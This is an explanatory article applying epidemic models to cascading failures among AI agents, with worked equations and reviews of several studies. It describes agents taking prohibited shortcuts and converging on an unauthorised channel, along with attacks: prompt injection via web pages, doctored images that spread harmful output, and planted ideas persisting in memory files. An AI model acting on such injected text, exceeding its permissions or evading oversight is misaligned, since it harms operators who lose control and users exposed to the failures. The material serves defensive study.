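# Cascading failures in populations of AI agents: thresholds, equilibria and the effect of interventions

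## What counts as a cascading failure among AI agents, and what is a population model?

A cascading failure among AI agents starts in one or a few agents and spreads to others through the messages, files and shared resources that connect them. In an invented example, an assistant in a company's purchasing department reads a supplier's web page containing a claim, addressed to AI readers, that the supplier's invoices need no second approval. The assistant saves the claim to its notes as if it were company policy, and a week later includes it in a report on purchasing procedures. An assistant in the finance department reads the report, saves the false rule to its own notes and starts approving the invoices, although nobody attacked it and it never saw the web page. If an engineer now deletes the purchasing assistant's note, other assistants can still read the rule in the report on the shared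 drive.

An agent is a large language model (a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text) together with software that lets it act. According to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, this software usually includes access to tools, a way to take in observations, and memory. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, distinguish two forms of memory. Short-term memory is the context window, the text the model can use during one session. Long-term or persistent memory is whatever the agent stores outside the model and retrieves in later sessions.

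The line on the supplier's page was a prompt injection. This is text that someone plants in material an agent will read, and the agent follows it as if its user had written it. Agents are vulnerable to this because their instructions and the material they read both arrive as text, and Zhang and colleagues locate the weak point at the boundary between the two.

The purchasing report is an artifact, meaning a document, code file or other lasting object that agents write and read. Artifacts can spread a failure through many agents. The deepest chain in the experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) began when an assistant was compromised at time step 5 and ended at step 44. It included seven more assistants, each compromised by an artifact that the previous one had created.

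A compromised agent is in the failed state, and a susceptible agent works normally but could enter that state. Many papers call compromised agents "infected", which suggests an attacker, but an ordinary mistake can also compromise an agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of a forecasting agent that misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. A procurement agent then orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the trucks.

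### Transmission, overload and common causes

A manager who finds forty agents misbehaving on a Monday morning could be looking at any of three quite different things.

One is transmission, in which the failed state itself passes from agent to agent, as the false approval rule did. The security non-profit OWASP lists cascading failures of this kind among the ten main risks of agent software. According to the security company Tenable (2025), the OWASP entry describes a single error or false signal in one agent that spreads through interlinked agents and does more damage as it goes.

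Failures can also spread when overload shifts from one component to the next, even if no bad content passes between them. When a component stalls, its work moves to the others, and the extra work can bring down a healthy one. Agents that share a quota of calls to a model are exposed to this kind of overload, which can sustain itself after its trigger has gone. Real failures may mix overload with transmission. Reid and colleagues imagine a grid-management agent that reports a weakened substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A public-communications agent misreads this as "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand overloads the substation and causes a blackout.

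The remaining possibility is a common cause, where the agents don't affect each other but all fail because they share a weakness. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents built on one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern that the base model misclassifies, all five agents miss it, and their agreement looks like confidence. An update to a shared model can make thousands of agents fail together within the hour, which is one reason Reid and colleagues want every updated agent retested.

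These failures need different remedies. Cutting the links between agents stops transmission, but it does not fix a bad model update, which the operator has to roll back. Cutting links can even worsen an overload, because fewer agents can take on the displaced work.

The patterns are hard to tell apart. Transmission leaves evidence, since each compromised agent must have read something from an earlier one. But agents that exchange messages often also share a model, a set of instructions and a document store, so a shared cause could explain their failures too. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* with reports that OpenAI agents had converged on one unauthorised message board. A hidden channel between the agents, common task inputs or independent discovery could each explain this.

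Epidemic models describe transmission. An analyst who fits one to a common-cause failure will still get a transmission rate, even though the failure didn't spread from agent to agent.

### Sorting agents into states

In a compartment model, the modeller sorts a population of agents into a few states (the compartments), writes down the rates at which agents move between them, and calculates how the share in each state changes over time.

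The simplest useful population model has two states, susceptible and compromised, and two rates. The transmission rate, b, is the number of new compromises that one compromised agent causes per unit of time when all other agents are susceptible. The removal rate, g, is the rate at which a compromised agent recovers, is cleaned or is isolated. A cleaned agent immediately becomes susceptible again. Suppose there are one million agents, with b = 0.4 per hour and g = 0.1 per hour. A compromised agent in a clean population compromises another about every two and a half hours and stays compromised for ten hours on average.

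As the failure spreads, more and more of its chances to spread fall on agents that already have it. With half the population compromised, half of those chances go to waste. The hourly flows look like this:

| Compromised agents | New compromises per hour | Removals per hour | Net change per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 400 | 100 | about +300 |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | +50,000 |
| 750,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 | 0 |
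| 900,000 | 36,000 | 90,000 | −54,000 |

When 750,000 agents are compromised, the two flows are equal and the total stops changing, although individual agents still move in and out of the compromised state. This is called an equilibrium. It is stable, meaning that small disturbances fade, because the total rises whenever it is below 750,000 and falls whenever it is above.

Zero compromised agents is also an equilibrium, because there are no compromised agents to spread the failure to others. At these rates, however, it is unstable. If a few agents are compromised, their number moves away from zero and does not return.

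If the operator cleans faster, the equilibrium number of compromised agents falls to 500,000 at g = 0.2 and 250,000 at g = 0.3. It reaches zero at g = 0.4, where removal has caught up with transmission, and zero is the stable state at that rate and above. A parameter value at which equilibria appear, vanish or exchange stability is called a bifurcation. The effect of an intervention depends heavily on whether it moves the system across one. Doubling the cleaning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 still leaves half a million agents compromised, but raising it by the same amount from 0.3 to 0.4 eventually clears them all.

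The arithmetic assumes that each agent is equally likely to interact with any other, which makes it a mean-field model. It also assumes that cleaned agents are as easy to infect as before. If cleaned agents become immune instead, the model needs a third state, recovered, and the outbreak eventually dies out while some agents are still susceptible. Epidemiologists call the first version SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) and the second SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered).

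The choice between SIS and SIR is partly empirical. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) tracked alarm spreading from one agent through a simulated crowd in an evacuation shelter. The alarm settled at a lasting level, which resembles SIS, and the SIR curve fitted worse, as expected when nothing in the simulation gave agents immunity. But neither model could match both phases of the observed curve with a single pair of rates, so treating b and g as constant is an approximation even for a small simulated crowd.

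Other papers use the same models with less data behind their rates. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on AI assistants, uses an SIS model in which each compromised agent has a fixed chance per cycle of being cleaned by a person or a program. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) uses an SIR model to decide which agents an extremist message reaches, so the spread is an input to the experiment, not evidence of how agents behave. Its default infection figure of 0.45 is a probability per neighbour per step, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.4 above. A compromised agent with ten susceptible neighbours would compromise four or five of them in one step, on average.

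Wu and colleagues add a fourth state, exposed, for an agent that has received bad material but has not yet acted on it. They measured how often exposed agents went on to do harm. They write that measuring the contact and recovery rates of a whole population still requires experiments on instrumented clusters of agents.

### From disease to computer viruses to agents

The approach comes from epidemiology. Kermack and McKendrick's *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927) showed that if everyone is equally susceptible at the start and one infection confers complete immunity, an epidemic can end while there are still people left to infect, even if the germ does not weaken. At or below a threshold population density, an infected newcomer sets off no epidemic. Above it, the epidemic grows until the density of susceptible people has dropped to about the threshold, and then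 it wanes, sometimes after infecting only a small proportion of those initially susceptible.

Kermack and McKendrick also noticed that when a population is just below its threshold, a slight rise in density or infectivity can cause a large epidemic. They thought this might explain why large outbreaks so often seem to start for no reason.

A 1932 sequel dropped their assumption that recovered people are immune and also let new people enter the population, according to MacTutor's *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, a set of summaries from a history-of-mathematics archive. A threshold still exists, and with births or immigration the disease can settle into a steady state.

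Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the idea to computer viruses in 1991. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) describe their models in *Computer Viruses*. A machine is either infected or not. Each day an infected machine has some chance of passing the virus on, which they call the virus's birth rate, and some chance of being found and cleaned, the death rate. Cleaned machines return to the uninfected pool, so this is the two-state model again. In a simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off. With a birth rate 10% below the death rate, the number fluctuated and the virus died out.

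*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) compares the theory with six years of incident records from several hundred thousand PCs. Fewer than a tenth of the thousands of known viruses had ever appeared in a real incident. Kephart and White attributed this partly to many viruses lying below the epidemic threshold.

Viruses that attach themselves to program files declined sharply in the early 1990s. White and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to Microsoft Windows rather than to antivirus software. Windows often failed to start on a machine with such a virus in memory, so users had to get rid of the virus before they could work again, even if they didn't know what was wrong. Viruses in the boot sector of a disk let Windows run normally, so they went unnoticed and came to dominate. In the terms used above, conspicuous damage had raised g for the file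 viruses. By the same reasoning, a compromised agent that keeps doing its job well is more worrying than one that visibly fails.

AI agents also seem to have this structure of risk, because they have contacts, can adopt a failed state from a contact, and can pass it on before anyone clears the failure. That would make them a third domain alongside pandemics and computer viruses, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) suggests might be the only two.

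A computer virus is code on a machine, but the failure Wu and colleagues describe is in the text in a particular session's context. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change. They count sessions rather than models because the same model can be compromised in one conversation and clean in another at the same time. A reset session becomes susceptible again, with no lasting immunity.

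Wiping an agent's context does not always remove a planted idea. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages and lost their conversation history between sessions. Some planted ideas survived up to ten handovers because agents had written them into their own files. The removal rate in a model therefore has to reflect how fast someone cleans the agents' memory as well as their conversations. Even after every agent is clean, a file containing the idea on a shared drive can restart the spread.

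The other difference is that text changes as agents retell it. In one chain that Papadopoulos and colleagues report, a message about dependence on the American technological ecosystem became, after some handovers, a remark about the Linux machines the agents were running on. In another, an argument for AI rights lost its mention of rights but kept the instruction to treat the next mind kindly and pass the practice on. The share of agents that picked up the altered message did not necessarily fall as the original content was lost.

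This makes it hard for a modeller to decide which agents to count as infected. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a team of coding agents, they counted an agent as infected only if its memory file contained a clear argument for the original ideology. In the ten-handover chains, they counted any agent whose files held material likely to be passed on. The agent musing about Linux machines counts as infected only under the second rule.

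## When does a failure die out, and when does it settle in?

Whatever rule a modeller uses to decide which agents are compromised, the two-state model needs only their share of the population, c. Only a share 1 − c of attempts reach a susceptible agent, so new compromises raise c by b·c(1 − c) per hour, while removal lowers it by g·c:

dc/dt = b·c(1 − c) − g·c

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. That side equals c[b(1 − c) − g], so there are two equilibria, c = 0 and c = 1 − g/b.

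The reproduction number, R0, helps to explain the second equilibrium. R0 is the average number of agents that one compromised agent goes on to compromise when all the others are susceptible. In this model a compromised agent spreads the failure at rate b for an average time of 1/g, so R0 = b/g. When a share c of agents is already compromised, only R0·(1 − c) of those attempts reach a susceptible agent. This equals one when c = 1 − g/b, so each compromised agent compromises one other on average before it is cleaned, and the total holds steady. In the running example (b = 0.4 and g = 0.1 per hour), R0 is 4, so the total settled at 75%, where three in four attempts reach agents that are already compromised.

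### How the two equilibria exchange stability

Suppose something pushes the share away from an equilibrium by a small amount x. Near the equilibrium, the curve of dc/dt against c is almost a straight line, so x changes at a rate of about s·x, where s is the slope of the curve at the equilibrium. The disturbance fades if s is negative and grows if s is positive. Replacing the curve with its tangent is called linearising.

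The slope at c is b − g − 2bc, which equals b − g at c = 0 and g − b at c = 1 − g/b. These values have opposite signs, so when one equilibrium is stable, the other is unstable.

If transmission is faster than removal (b > g), zero is unstable and the share of agents with the failure moves to 1 − g/b. If removal is faster (b < g), zero is stable and 1 − g/b is negative, so no population can reach it. At b = g the two equilibria meet at zero and exchange stability, which is called a transcritical bifurcation.

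The resting level grows from zero without a jump. With b = 0.4, an operator who cleans at g = 0.39, just below the threshold, ends up with 2.5% of the agents compromised, or 25,000 in a million. The threshold is also the same whether cleaning is slowing down or speeding up, so if cleaning slows and later returns to its old speed, the compromised share eventually returns to its old level.

### From one agent to half a million

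The slope at zero is also the growth rate of a young outbreak. In the running example it is 0.3 per hour, so the number of compromised agents doubles every 2.3 hours. Solving the equation for an outbreak that starts with one agent among N gives the time at which the compromised share reaches c:

t = [ln N + ln(c(b − g) / (b − g − bc))] / (b − g)

For half of a population of one million agents, this is (13.8 + 0.4)/0.3, or about 47 hours. The outbreak stays small for most of that time, reaching 1,000 agents after 23 hours and 10,000, or 1% of the population, after 31. It then grows from 100,000 to 500,000 in under nine hours.

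Faster cleaning lowers the resting level, as the previous section showed, and it also slows the climb:

| Removal rate g (per hour) | R0 | Early doubling time | Resting level | Time from one agent to half the resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2.3 hours | 750,000 | 45 hours |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.5 hours | 500,000 | 66 hours |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 6.9 hours | 250,000 | 124 hours |
| 0.4 | 1 | no growth | 0 | – |

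At g = 0.3 the outbreak never reaches half of the population, and it takes about five days to reach even 125,000 agents.

The case g = 0.4 is odd. The linear term vanishes, leaving dc/dt = −0.4c², so the decline slows down as the share gets smaller. Suppose the population is at 75% when the operator raises g from 0.1 to 0.4. The share falls to 10% within 22 hours, but it needs ten days to reach 1% and more than three months to reach 0.1%. At g = 0.5 the decline is exponential, and the share reaches 0.1% in a little over two days. So an operator who wants to clear an outbreak in a reasonable time has to go past the threshold and not merely reach it. (In a real population chance would finish off the last few hundred compromised agents much sooner than the g = 0.4 curve suggests.)

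### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to make full use of this model for agents built on language models. Its agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that takes in images as well as text. LLaVA-1.5 is far weaker than current models, so the paper now matters more for its mathematics than for its evidence of how easily an attack on an agent succeeds.

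Each agent had a persona, a short chat history and an album of images. In every round, a program randomly split the population into askers and answerers and paired them. The asker chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the answerer replied and saved the image to its album. The failure spread through a doctored image that led agents to produce harmful text. An agent recovered when newer images pushed the doctored one out of its album.

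Gu and colleagues write β for the chance that a compromised asker passes the image to a susceptible answerer, and γ for the chance that a compromised agent recovers in a given round. Only askers can pass the image on, and a compromised agent is the asker in half of its rounds, so it causes β/2 new compromises per round in a clean population. In the notation used here, β/2 is b and γ is g, so their safety condition, β ≤ 2γ, is the threshold b ≤ g. Any defence that meets this condition eventually drives the compromised share to zero, though Gu and colleagues left open how to build one.

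Gu and colleagues use default rates of β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1 per round for their theoretical curves, the same as in the running example but with rounds in place of hours. They also assume that an agent carrying the image has a 95% chance of misbehaving in a given round. The model then predicts that 75% of agents carry the image and 71.25% misbehave. Their simulation of random pairing among 16,384 agents at fixed rates followed the theoretical curves. This confirms that the equation describes random pairing in a large population well, but it doesn't show that real agents pair up at random.

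The most quoted consequence of the paper's formula, given above, is that the time to reach a given share of agents grows with the logarithm of N. If every chat passes the image on and no agent recovers, going from a million agents to a billion adds about 14 rounds. In the running example, the same thousandfold increase adds 23 hours to the original 47. An attacker who compromises one agent per round needs a number of rounds proportional to N. In a population of 256, that attacker would have reached at most an eighth of the agents by round 32.

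In the best-known experiment, an image compromised almost all of one million agents within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues present this as the result of planting the image in one agent, although they started this run with it in 1,024 albums to save computation. By their formula, starting with one agent would have added at least 14 rounds. The smaller runs did begin with one agent, and with 256 agents the image typically led 90% of them to misbehave at least once within about 16 rounds. The claim that one agent is enough is therefore well supported at small scale but is an extrapolation at a million agents.

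Other results show that it is hard to change one rate alone. A longer album lowers g, because agents take longer to forget the doctored image, but it can also lower b. In one set of runs, 54% of agents were misbehaving at round 16 with an album of two images, 88% with six and 78% with ten. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop from six to ten to the larger number of harmless images, which made agents less likely to pick the doctored one.

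In a few failed attacks, the image kept spreading from album to album even though the agents stopped producing the exact harmful text. An observer who counted only misbehaviour would have concluded that the outbreak had ended or never started.

*AgentWorm* uses the same model, and its figures show how easily two different quantities can both be called R0. Each compromised assistant meets five others per cycle and compromises 40% to 84% of them, depending on the underlying language model. This gives reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2, which count new compromises per cycle. The ratio of transmission to removal is much higher, between 21 and 32, with only 5% of compromised assistants cleaned each cycle. Even with the most resistant language model, the compromised share settles near 95%.

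*AgentWorm* concludes that more frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent widespread compromise. This is true of the cleaning rates it considers, which go up to 50% per cycle. But by the paper's formula, cleaning would end the outbreak if it caught more than about 67% of compromised assistants per cycle for the most resistant model and 81% for the least resistant. Such rates may well be impractical.

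### Counting handoffs

In a real deployment, b has to come from something an operator can count, because agents don't meet in random pairs once per round. Wu and colleagues derive it from handoffs. An exposed session becomes compromised only if it adopts the bad material and acts on it or passes it on. It then hands the material to other sessions until it corrects itself or someone isolates or resets it. If d is the average number of handoffs a session makes while compromised, and q is the chance that each recipient adopts the material, then R0 = d·q.

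If a compromised session sends material to five recipients, and each independently adopts it with probability q = 0.4, the chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, uses the same product to show that halving the number of agents that read each message lowers R0 as much as halving the chance that a reader adopts its content. If a thousand agents share a forum and read every post, each post has 999 readers, so an adoption chance of just over 0.1% is enough to cross the threshold. Twelve of the 15 trading designs in the study share one model family. An attack tuned to that family would have about the same chance of success at almost every step.

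*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) tested the product of neighbour count and adoption rate in a small experiment. The researchers connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 and planted a false claim in one. A third of the neighbours that heard the claim adopted it, whether the first copy had two, four or five neighbours. The average number of adopters in the first step therefore rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and then 1.67. The constant adoption rate is expected, because the researchers gave every agent a reliability score for each report and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore shows how adoptions increase with the number of neighbours, but it can't measure how readily the model accepts false claims.

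It also shows why R0 describes only the start of an outbreak in a large population. When the first copy had five neighbours, it produced more than one new adopter on average, but the claim spread no further because all the other agents had already heard it.

Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R0 from a benchmark for related reasons. In their own tests, 40% to 95% of exposed agents carried out a harmful action, which gives some information about q but none about d. The tests don't measure q exactly, because an agent can pass bad material on without acting on it. Repeated contacts, limited capacity and checks on what agents may do can also move the threshold.

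### Mixed populations

Deployments often combine different kinds of agents, so an R0 measured on one kind can be badly misleading. When groups differ in how easily they catch an infection, the standard remedy, according to the review *Mathematical epidemiology*, is to count new cases separately for each pair of groups and arrange the counts in a table called the next-generation matrix.

Wu and colleagues adapt this to agents. For each pair of agent types, they multiply the rate at which a compromised agent of the first type passes material to the second, the average time it stays compromised, and the chance that the recipient adopts the material. These products form a matrix, and R0 is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Once the mix of types has settled, R0 is the factor by which the number of cases changes from one generation to the next.

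Take an invented company with coding agents and reviewing agents:

| | caused by one compromised coder | caused by one compromised reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| New compromised coders | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| New compromised reviewers | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A team that tested the coders alone would find that each compromised coder compromises an average of 0.5 others, so an outbreak would halve with every generation. Testing the reviewers alone would give the same result, so both groups would appear safe.

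When coders and reviewers are connected and one coder is compromised, the first generation has an average of 0.5 coders and 0.6 reviewers, or 1.1 agents in total. The next three generations average 1.57, 2.09 and 2.82 agents. The growth factor settles at 0.5 + √(1.2 × 0.6), about 1.35, which is R0 for the mixture.

The failure grows because it passes between coders and reviewers, though neither group could sustain it alone. One compromised coder starts a chain among coders that totals two agents before it dies out (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). Those two compromise 1.2 reviewers, whose own chains bring the total to 2.4 reviewers. Those 2.4 reviewers then compromise 2.88 coders, almost three times as many as started the loop.

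Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives the general condition for two types that are each below the threshold alone. The mixture sustains the failure when the product of the two cross-type numbers is greater than the product of the amounts by which the two within-type numbers fall short of one. Here the first product is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 and the second is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the failure persists. Matsuoka's own example pairs networked agents, which write to shared memory, with more isolated agents that read some of what the networked agents write. The within-type numbers are 0.75 and 0.45, but the pair has an R0 of 1.092. Tighter isolation and faster removal lower this to 0.381. Matsuoka makes clear that all of these values are made up for illustration, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

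Matsuoka puts the source of the failure in the rows of the matrix, while Wu and colleagues put it in the columns. The spectral radius is the same either way, but a reader who confuses the two conventions will protect the wrong interface.

### Below the threshold, and above it by luck

A failure with an R0 below one can still spread to many agents before it dies out. One compromised agent compromises R0 others on average, those compromise R0² more, and so on. The average total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − R0), which is 2 agents at R0 = 0.5, 5 at 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

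Cascade sizes vary widely around these averages. In the two-state model at R0 = 0.9, more than half of all first cases compromise no other agent, so the average of ten depends on occasional much larger cascades. A run of harmless incidents is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be small.

In a mixed population, the average size of a cascade also depends on which kind of agent fails first. Suppose the company above cleans both kinds of agent twice as fast, which halves every number in its table and lowers R0 to 0.67. The matrix version of the formula in Wu and colleagues then gives an average of 2.7 agents for a cascade that starts with a coder and 3.5 for one that starts with a reviewer.

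Above the threshold, luck can still end an outbreak while it is small. The next thing to happen to a lone compromised agent is either that it compromises another, with probability b/(b + g), or that someone cleans it, with probability g/(b + g). Let z be the chance that an outbreak from one agent eventually dies out by luck. If the agent is cleaned first, the outbreak is over. If it compromises another first, there are two agents and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability z². So

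z = g/(b + g) + z²·b/(b + g)

Above the threshold, the solution is z = g/b, or 1/R0. In the running example, a quarter of single introductions die out without anyone noticing a trend, and at g = 0.3 three quarters do. Five simultaneous introductions all die out with probability (1/R0)⁵, which is about 0.1% in the running example and 24% at g = 0.3.

The 47-hour figure needs the same qualification because it comes from the smooth average curve. A real outbreak may die early. If it takes off, its first few hours determine how far ahead of or behind that curve it runs. In the running example, the time to reach half a million agents varies by about four hours either way among outbreaks that take off.

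Simulations by Niu and colleagues show that chance makes the threshold less distinct in a small population. They ran false claims through networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents adopted the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at an R0 of 0.64 and in 19.6% at 1.20. Even at 2.4, only 58% of runs became outbreaks, almost exactly the 1 − 1/R0 that the formula predicts. The outbreak rate does not change sharply at R0 = 1, so an operator with a few dozen agents could go a long time without being able to tell which side of the threshold the system is on.

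The formula 1/R0 assumes that compromised agents differ only by chance in how many others they reach. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found more variation than that, with a few agents doing most of the spreading. It measures this variation with a dispersion parameter, which is small when most agents infect nobody and a few infect many. The two-state model corresponds to a value of 1. With a value of 0.2 and R0 still at 4, about two thirds of single introductions would die out instead of a quarter. The outbreaks that did take off would tend to do so abruptly, through one very well-connected agent.

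### Where the first case comes from

An outbreak needs a first compromised agent, which can arise without an attacker. Wu and colleagues use the term "accidental mutation" for a spontaneous fault in which an agent doing legitimate work finds a prohibited shortcut that no other agent suggested. If each decision has a small probability p of producing such a fault, the probability of at least one in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M, or about M·p when M·p is well below one.

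Suppose each of the million agents makes ten decisions an hour and p is one in a billion. The population makes ten million decisions an hour, so a fault arises about once every hundred hours, and the chance of at least one in a 30-day month is 99.9%. In the running example, three in four of these faults take off, so the average wait for a lasting outbreak is less than six days, even though a single agent would average more than ten thousand years between faults.

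Making the agents ten times less prone to such faults would lengthen the wait for an outbreak to about eight weeks, but the outbreak would still settle at 75%. If the removal rate were instead raised to 0.5 per hour, about seven faults would still occur each month, but each would lead to a cascade of five agents on average, compromising about 36 of the million agents in total. Zero is not strictly an equilibrium while faults keep arriving, but at most moments no agent would be compromised.

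The calculation treats faults as independent, but Wu and colleagues point out that shared instructions, shared workloads and a common model version can make them cluster. Clustering makes a quiet month more likely for the same average number of faults. It also means several first cases may arrive together, and five simultaneous cases almost never die out by chance when R0 is 4.

Values of p this small are hard to measure by testing. Some of the models that Wu and colleagues tested took no harmful action in 20 legitimate tasks, but at 95% confidence their true rate of harmful action could still be as high as 13.9%. Showing by the same method that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion decisions without a fault.

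## What does a model with hidden compromise, detection and patching predict?

In the two-state model, an agent starts spreading the failure as soon as it catches it, and the operator's only remedy is cleaning. A real compromise can lie dormant for days before anything looks wrong. The security team then has to find the agent, isolate it and fix the weakness that let the attack in. Schastlivaia and Karjauv (2025) built a model that includes these steps. They wrote it for the AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge, a weekend hackathon that Apart Research ran with PIBBSS and Timaeus in July 2025. The project contains mistakes, including one that reverses the effect of patching, but they are easy to correct because the model has only four equations.

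Each agent is susceptible, exposed, infected or removed. An attack has compromised an exposed agent, but the agent still behaves normally, nobody has noticed, and it does not spread the failure. An infected agent is also compromised, and it misbehaves and spreads the failure. A removed agent is isolated, patched or switched off.

An exposed session in Wu and colleagues' model may still reject the bad material, but every exposed agent in the hackathon model has already been compromised and will misbehave unless the operator replaces it first.

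With S, E, I and R for the number of agents in each state and N for the total, the equations are:

dS/dt = νR − bSI/N − αS + μ(N − S)

dE/dt = bSI/N + αS − σE − μE

dI/dt = σE − gI − μI

dR/dt = gI − νR − μR

| Rate | What happens at this rate | Range per day | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | An infected agent compromises others | 0.002–0.055 | Attack tests on agents |
| α | Outside attackers compromise each susceptible agent | 0.0001–0.005 | Threat intelligence |
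| σ | An exposed agent becomes infected | 0.02–1 | A model of the stages of a cyberattack |
| g | The operator detects and isolates an infected agent | 0.01–0.3 | Industry figures on detection times |
| ν | A removed agent becomes susceptible again | 0.0005–0.05 | Software lifecycles |
| μ | The operator replaces an agent with a new, susceptible one | 0.0001–0.01 | Infrastructure data |

Schastlivaia and Karjauv solved the equations with a physics-informed neural network, which takes a time as input and estimates the four populations at that time. Training penalises the network for failing to match the data, starting from the wrong populations, or producing curves whose slopes violate the equations. This approach is useful for inferring unknown rates from noisy measurements, but here the rates came from success percentages and detection times, and there was no recorded outbreak to fit. A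 standard numerical method can solve four equations like these in well under a second, and the resting levels need only algebra.

### What a dormant period changes

Suppose agents in the running example (b = 0.4 and g = 0.1 per hour) spend an average of ten hours exposed before they start to misbehave, so σ = 0.1 per hour. This example leaves out turnover and outside attacks, and cleaned agents become susceptible again at once. R0 is still 4, because each compromised agent still spends ten hours spreading the failure. But the early growth rate drops from 0.3 to 0.1 per hour, so the outbreak doubles every 6.9 hours instead of every 2.3.

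Operators have extra time, but most compromised agents look healthy while the outbreak is growing, with two exposed agents for every infected one. An operator who finds and isolates 100 misbehaving agents still has about 200 compromised agents at work. At equilibrium, 75% of the population is compromised, the same as before, but half of the compromised agents look healthy.

In the hackathon model, the operator can detect infected agents but not exposed ones, whose compromise is still hidden. If a scanner also checked each agent's stored notes every 2.5 hours on average and never missed a planted instruction, it would catch four in five exposed agents before they became infected, and R0 would fall from 4 to 0.8. To get the same R0 by removing infected agents faster, the operator would have to find them in two hours instead of ten.

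The model also assumes that exposed agents don't spread the failure. This is doubtful, because the doctored image in *Agent Smith* sometimes kept spreading without the harmful text. If exposed agents in the running example spread the failure as readily as infected ones, R0 would be 8.

### The threshold and the resting level

With no outside attack (α = 0), a newly exposed agent becomes infected with probability σ/(σ + μ), since the operator may replace it first. It then stays infected for an average time of 1/(g + μ), so

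R0 = bσ / ((σ + μ)(g + μ))

Schastlivaia and Karjauv give R0 as b/(g + μ), which doesn't account for exposed agents that the operator replaces before they become infected. This omission usually changes R0 only slightly. But with the slowest activation and fastest turnover in their ranges, a third of exposed agents never become infected, and the formula gives an R0 of 1.29 when the correct value is 0.86.

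Above the threshold, the susceptible share settles at 1/R0, as in the two-state model. Setting the third equation to zero gives (g + μ)/σ exposed agents for every infected one, and the fourth gives g/(ν + μ) removed agents for every infected one. The four shares must add up to one, so

infected share = (1 − 1/R0) / (1 + (g + μ)/σ + g/(ν + μ))

With b = 0.05, g = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.001 per day, all within the ranges above, R0 is 4.5. If ν = 0.0005, the infected share settles at 10%.

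One simulated intervention cut R0 from 5.00 to 0.357. To achieve the same reduction through detection and replacement alone at b = 0.05, the operator would have to cut the average time an agent stays infected from 100 days to about a week. Any average below 20 days would eventually end the outbreak.

Halving b lowers R0 slightly more than doubling g does, so Schastlivaia and Karjauv's formula doesn't support their conclusion that better detection is the most effective way to lower R0. Detection has a bigger effect on the resting level in this example. Doubling g lowers the infected share from 10% to 4%, while halving b lowers it to 7%, because each detection also puts an agent in the removed state, where it stays for almost two years on average.

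### A patching rate that works backwards

Schastlivaia and Karjauv call ν the immunisation or patching rate. They expect a guardian model (a second model that protects the agents) and regular updates to raise it and leave fewer agents susceptible. In their equations, however, ν moves agents out of the removed state and back into the susceptible one. Raising it a hundredfold, from the bottom of their range to the top, has this effect in the example above:

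| State | Share at ν = 0.0005 | Share at ν = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 22% | 22% |
| Exposed | 1% | 7% |
| Infected | 10% | 60% |
| Removed | 67% | 12% |

With the faster "patching", the infected share rises sixfold. The susceptible share doesn't change, because the failure compromises agents as quickly as "patching" makes them susceptible again. No value of the "patching" rate ν can end an outbreak, since ν does not appear in R0. It makes more sense to read ν as the rate at which removed agents go back to work with the old weakness.

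The 10% in the first column can understate the share of working agents that are infected, because the removed state combines patched agents, which are working, with isolated ones, which are not. If all the removed agents are switched off, 30% of the agents still working are infected. Even 30% is too low in that case, because the equations have infected agents make most of their contacts with removed ones. If they contact only working agents, 70% of the working population ends up infected, whatever the value of ν.

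To repair the model, add a flow from susceptible to removed at a rate p, the rate at which the operator patches healthy agents. This means subtracting pS from the first equation and adding it to the fourth. Before any outbreak, patching and the loss of protection balance when pS = (ν + μ)R, which leaves a share (ν + μ)/(ν + μ + p) of the agents susceptible. The reproduction number in this partly patched population is therefore

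R0 × (ν + μ)/(ν + μ + p)

The formula for the infected share still holds with this number in place of R0. In the repaired model, ν is the rate at which protection lapses, for instance when someone restores an agent from an old backup.

The operator has to patch faster when patches wear off sooner. Ending the outbreak requires the patching rate p to exceed (ν + μ)(R0 − 1). At ν = 0.0005, the operator has to patch each susceptible agent about once every 190 days. At ν = 0.05, where protection lasts only about 20 days, the operator has to do so once every five to six days.

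In the model, replacement agents arrive unpatched. If they arrived with the patch installed, the 190 days would lengthen to more than three and a half years. All these times are averages based on a constant chance per day, so a fixed monthly patch cycle needs a different model.

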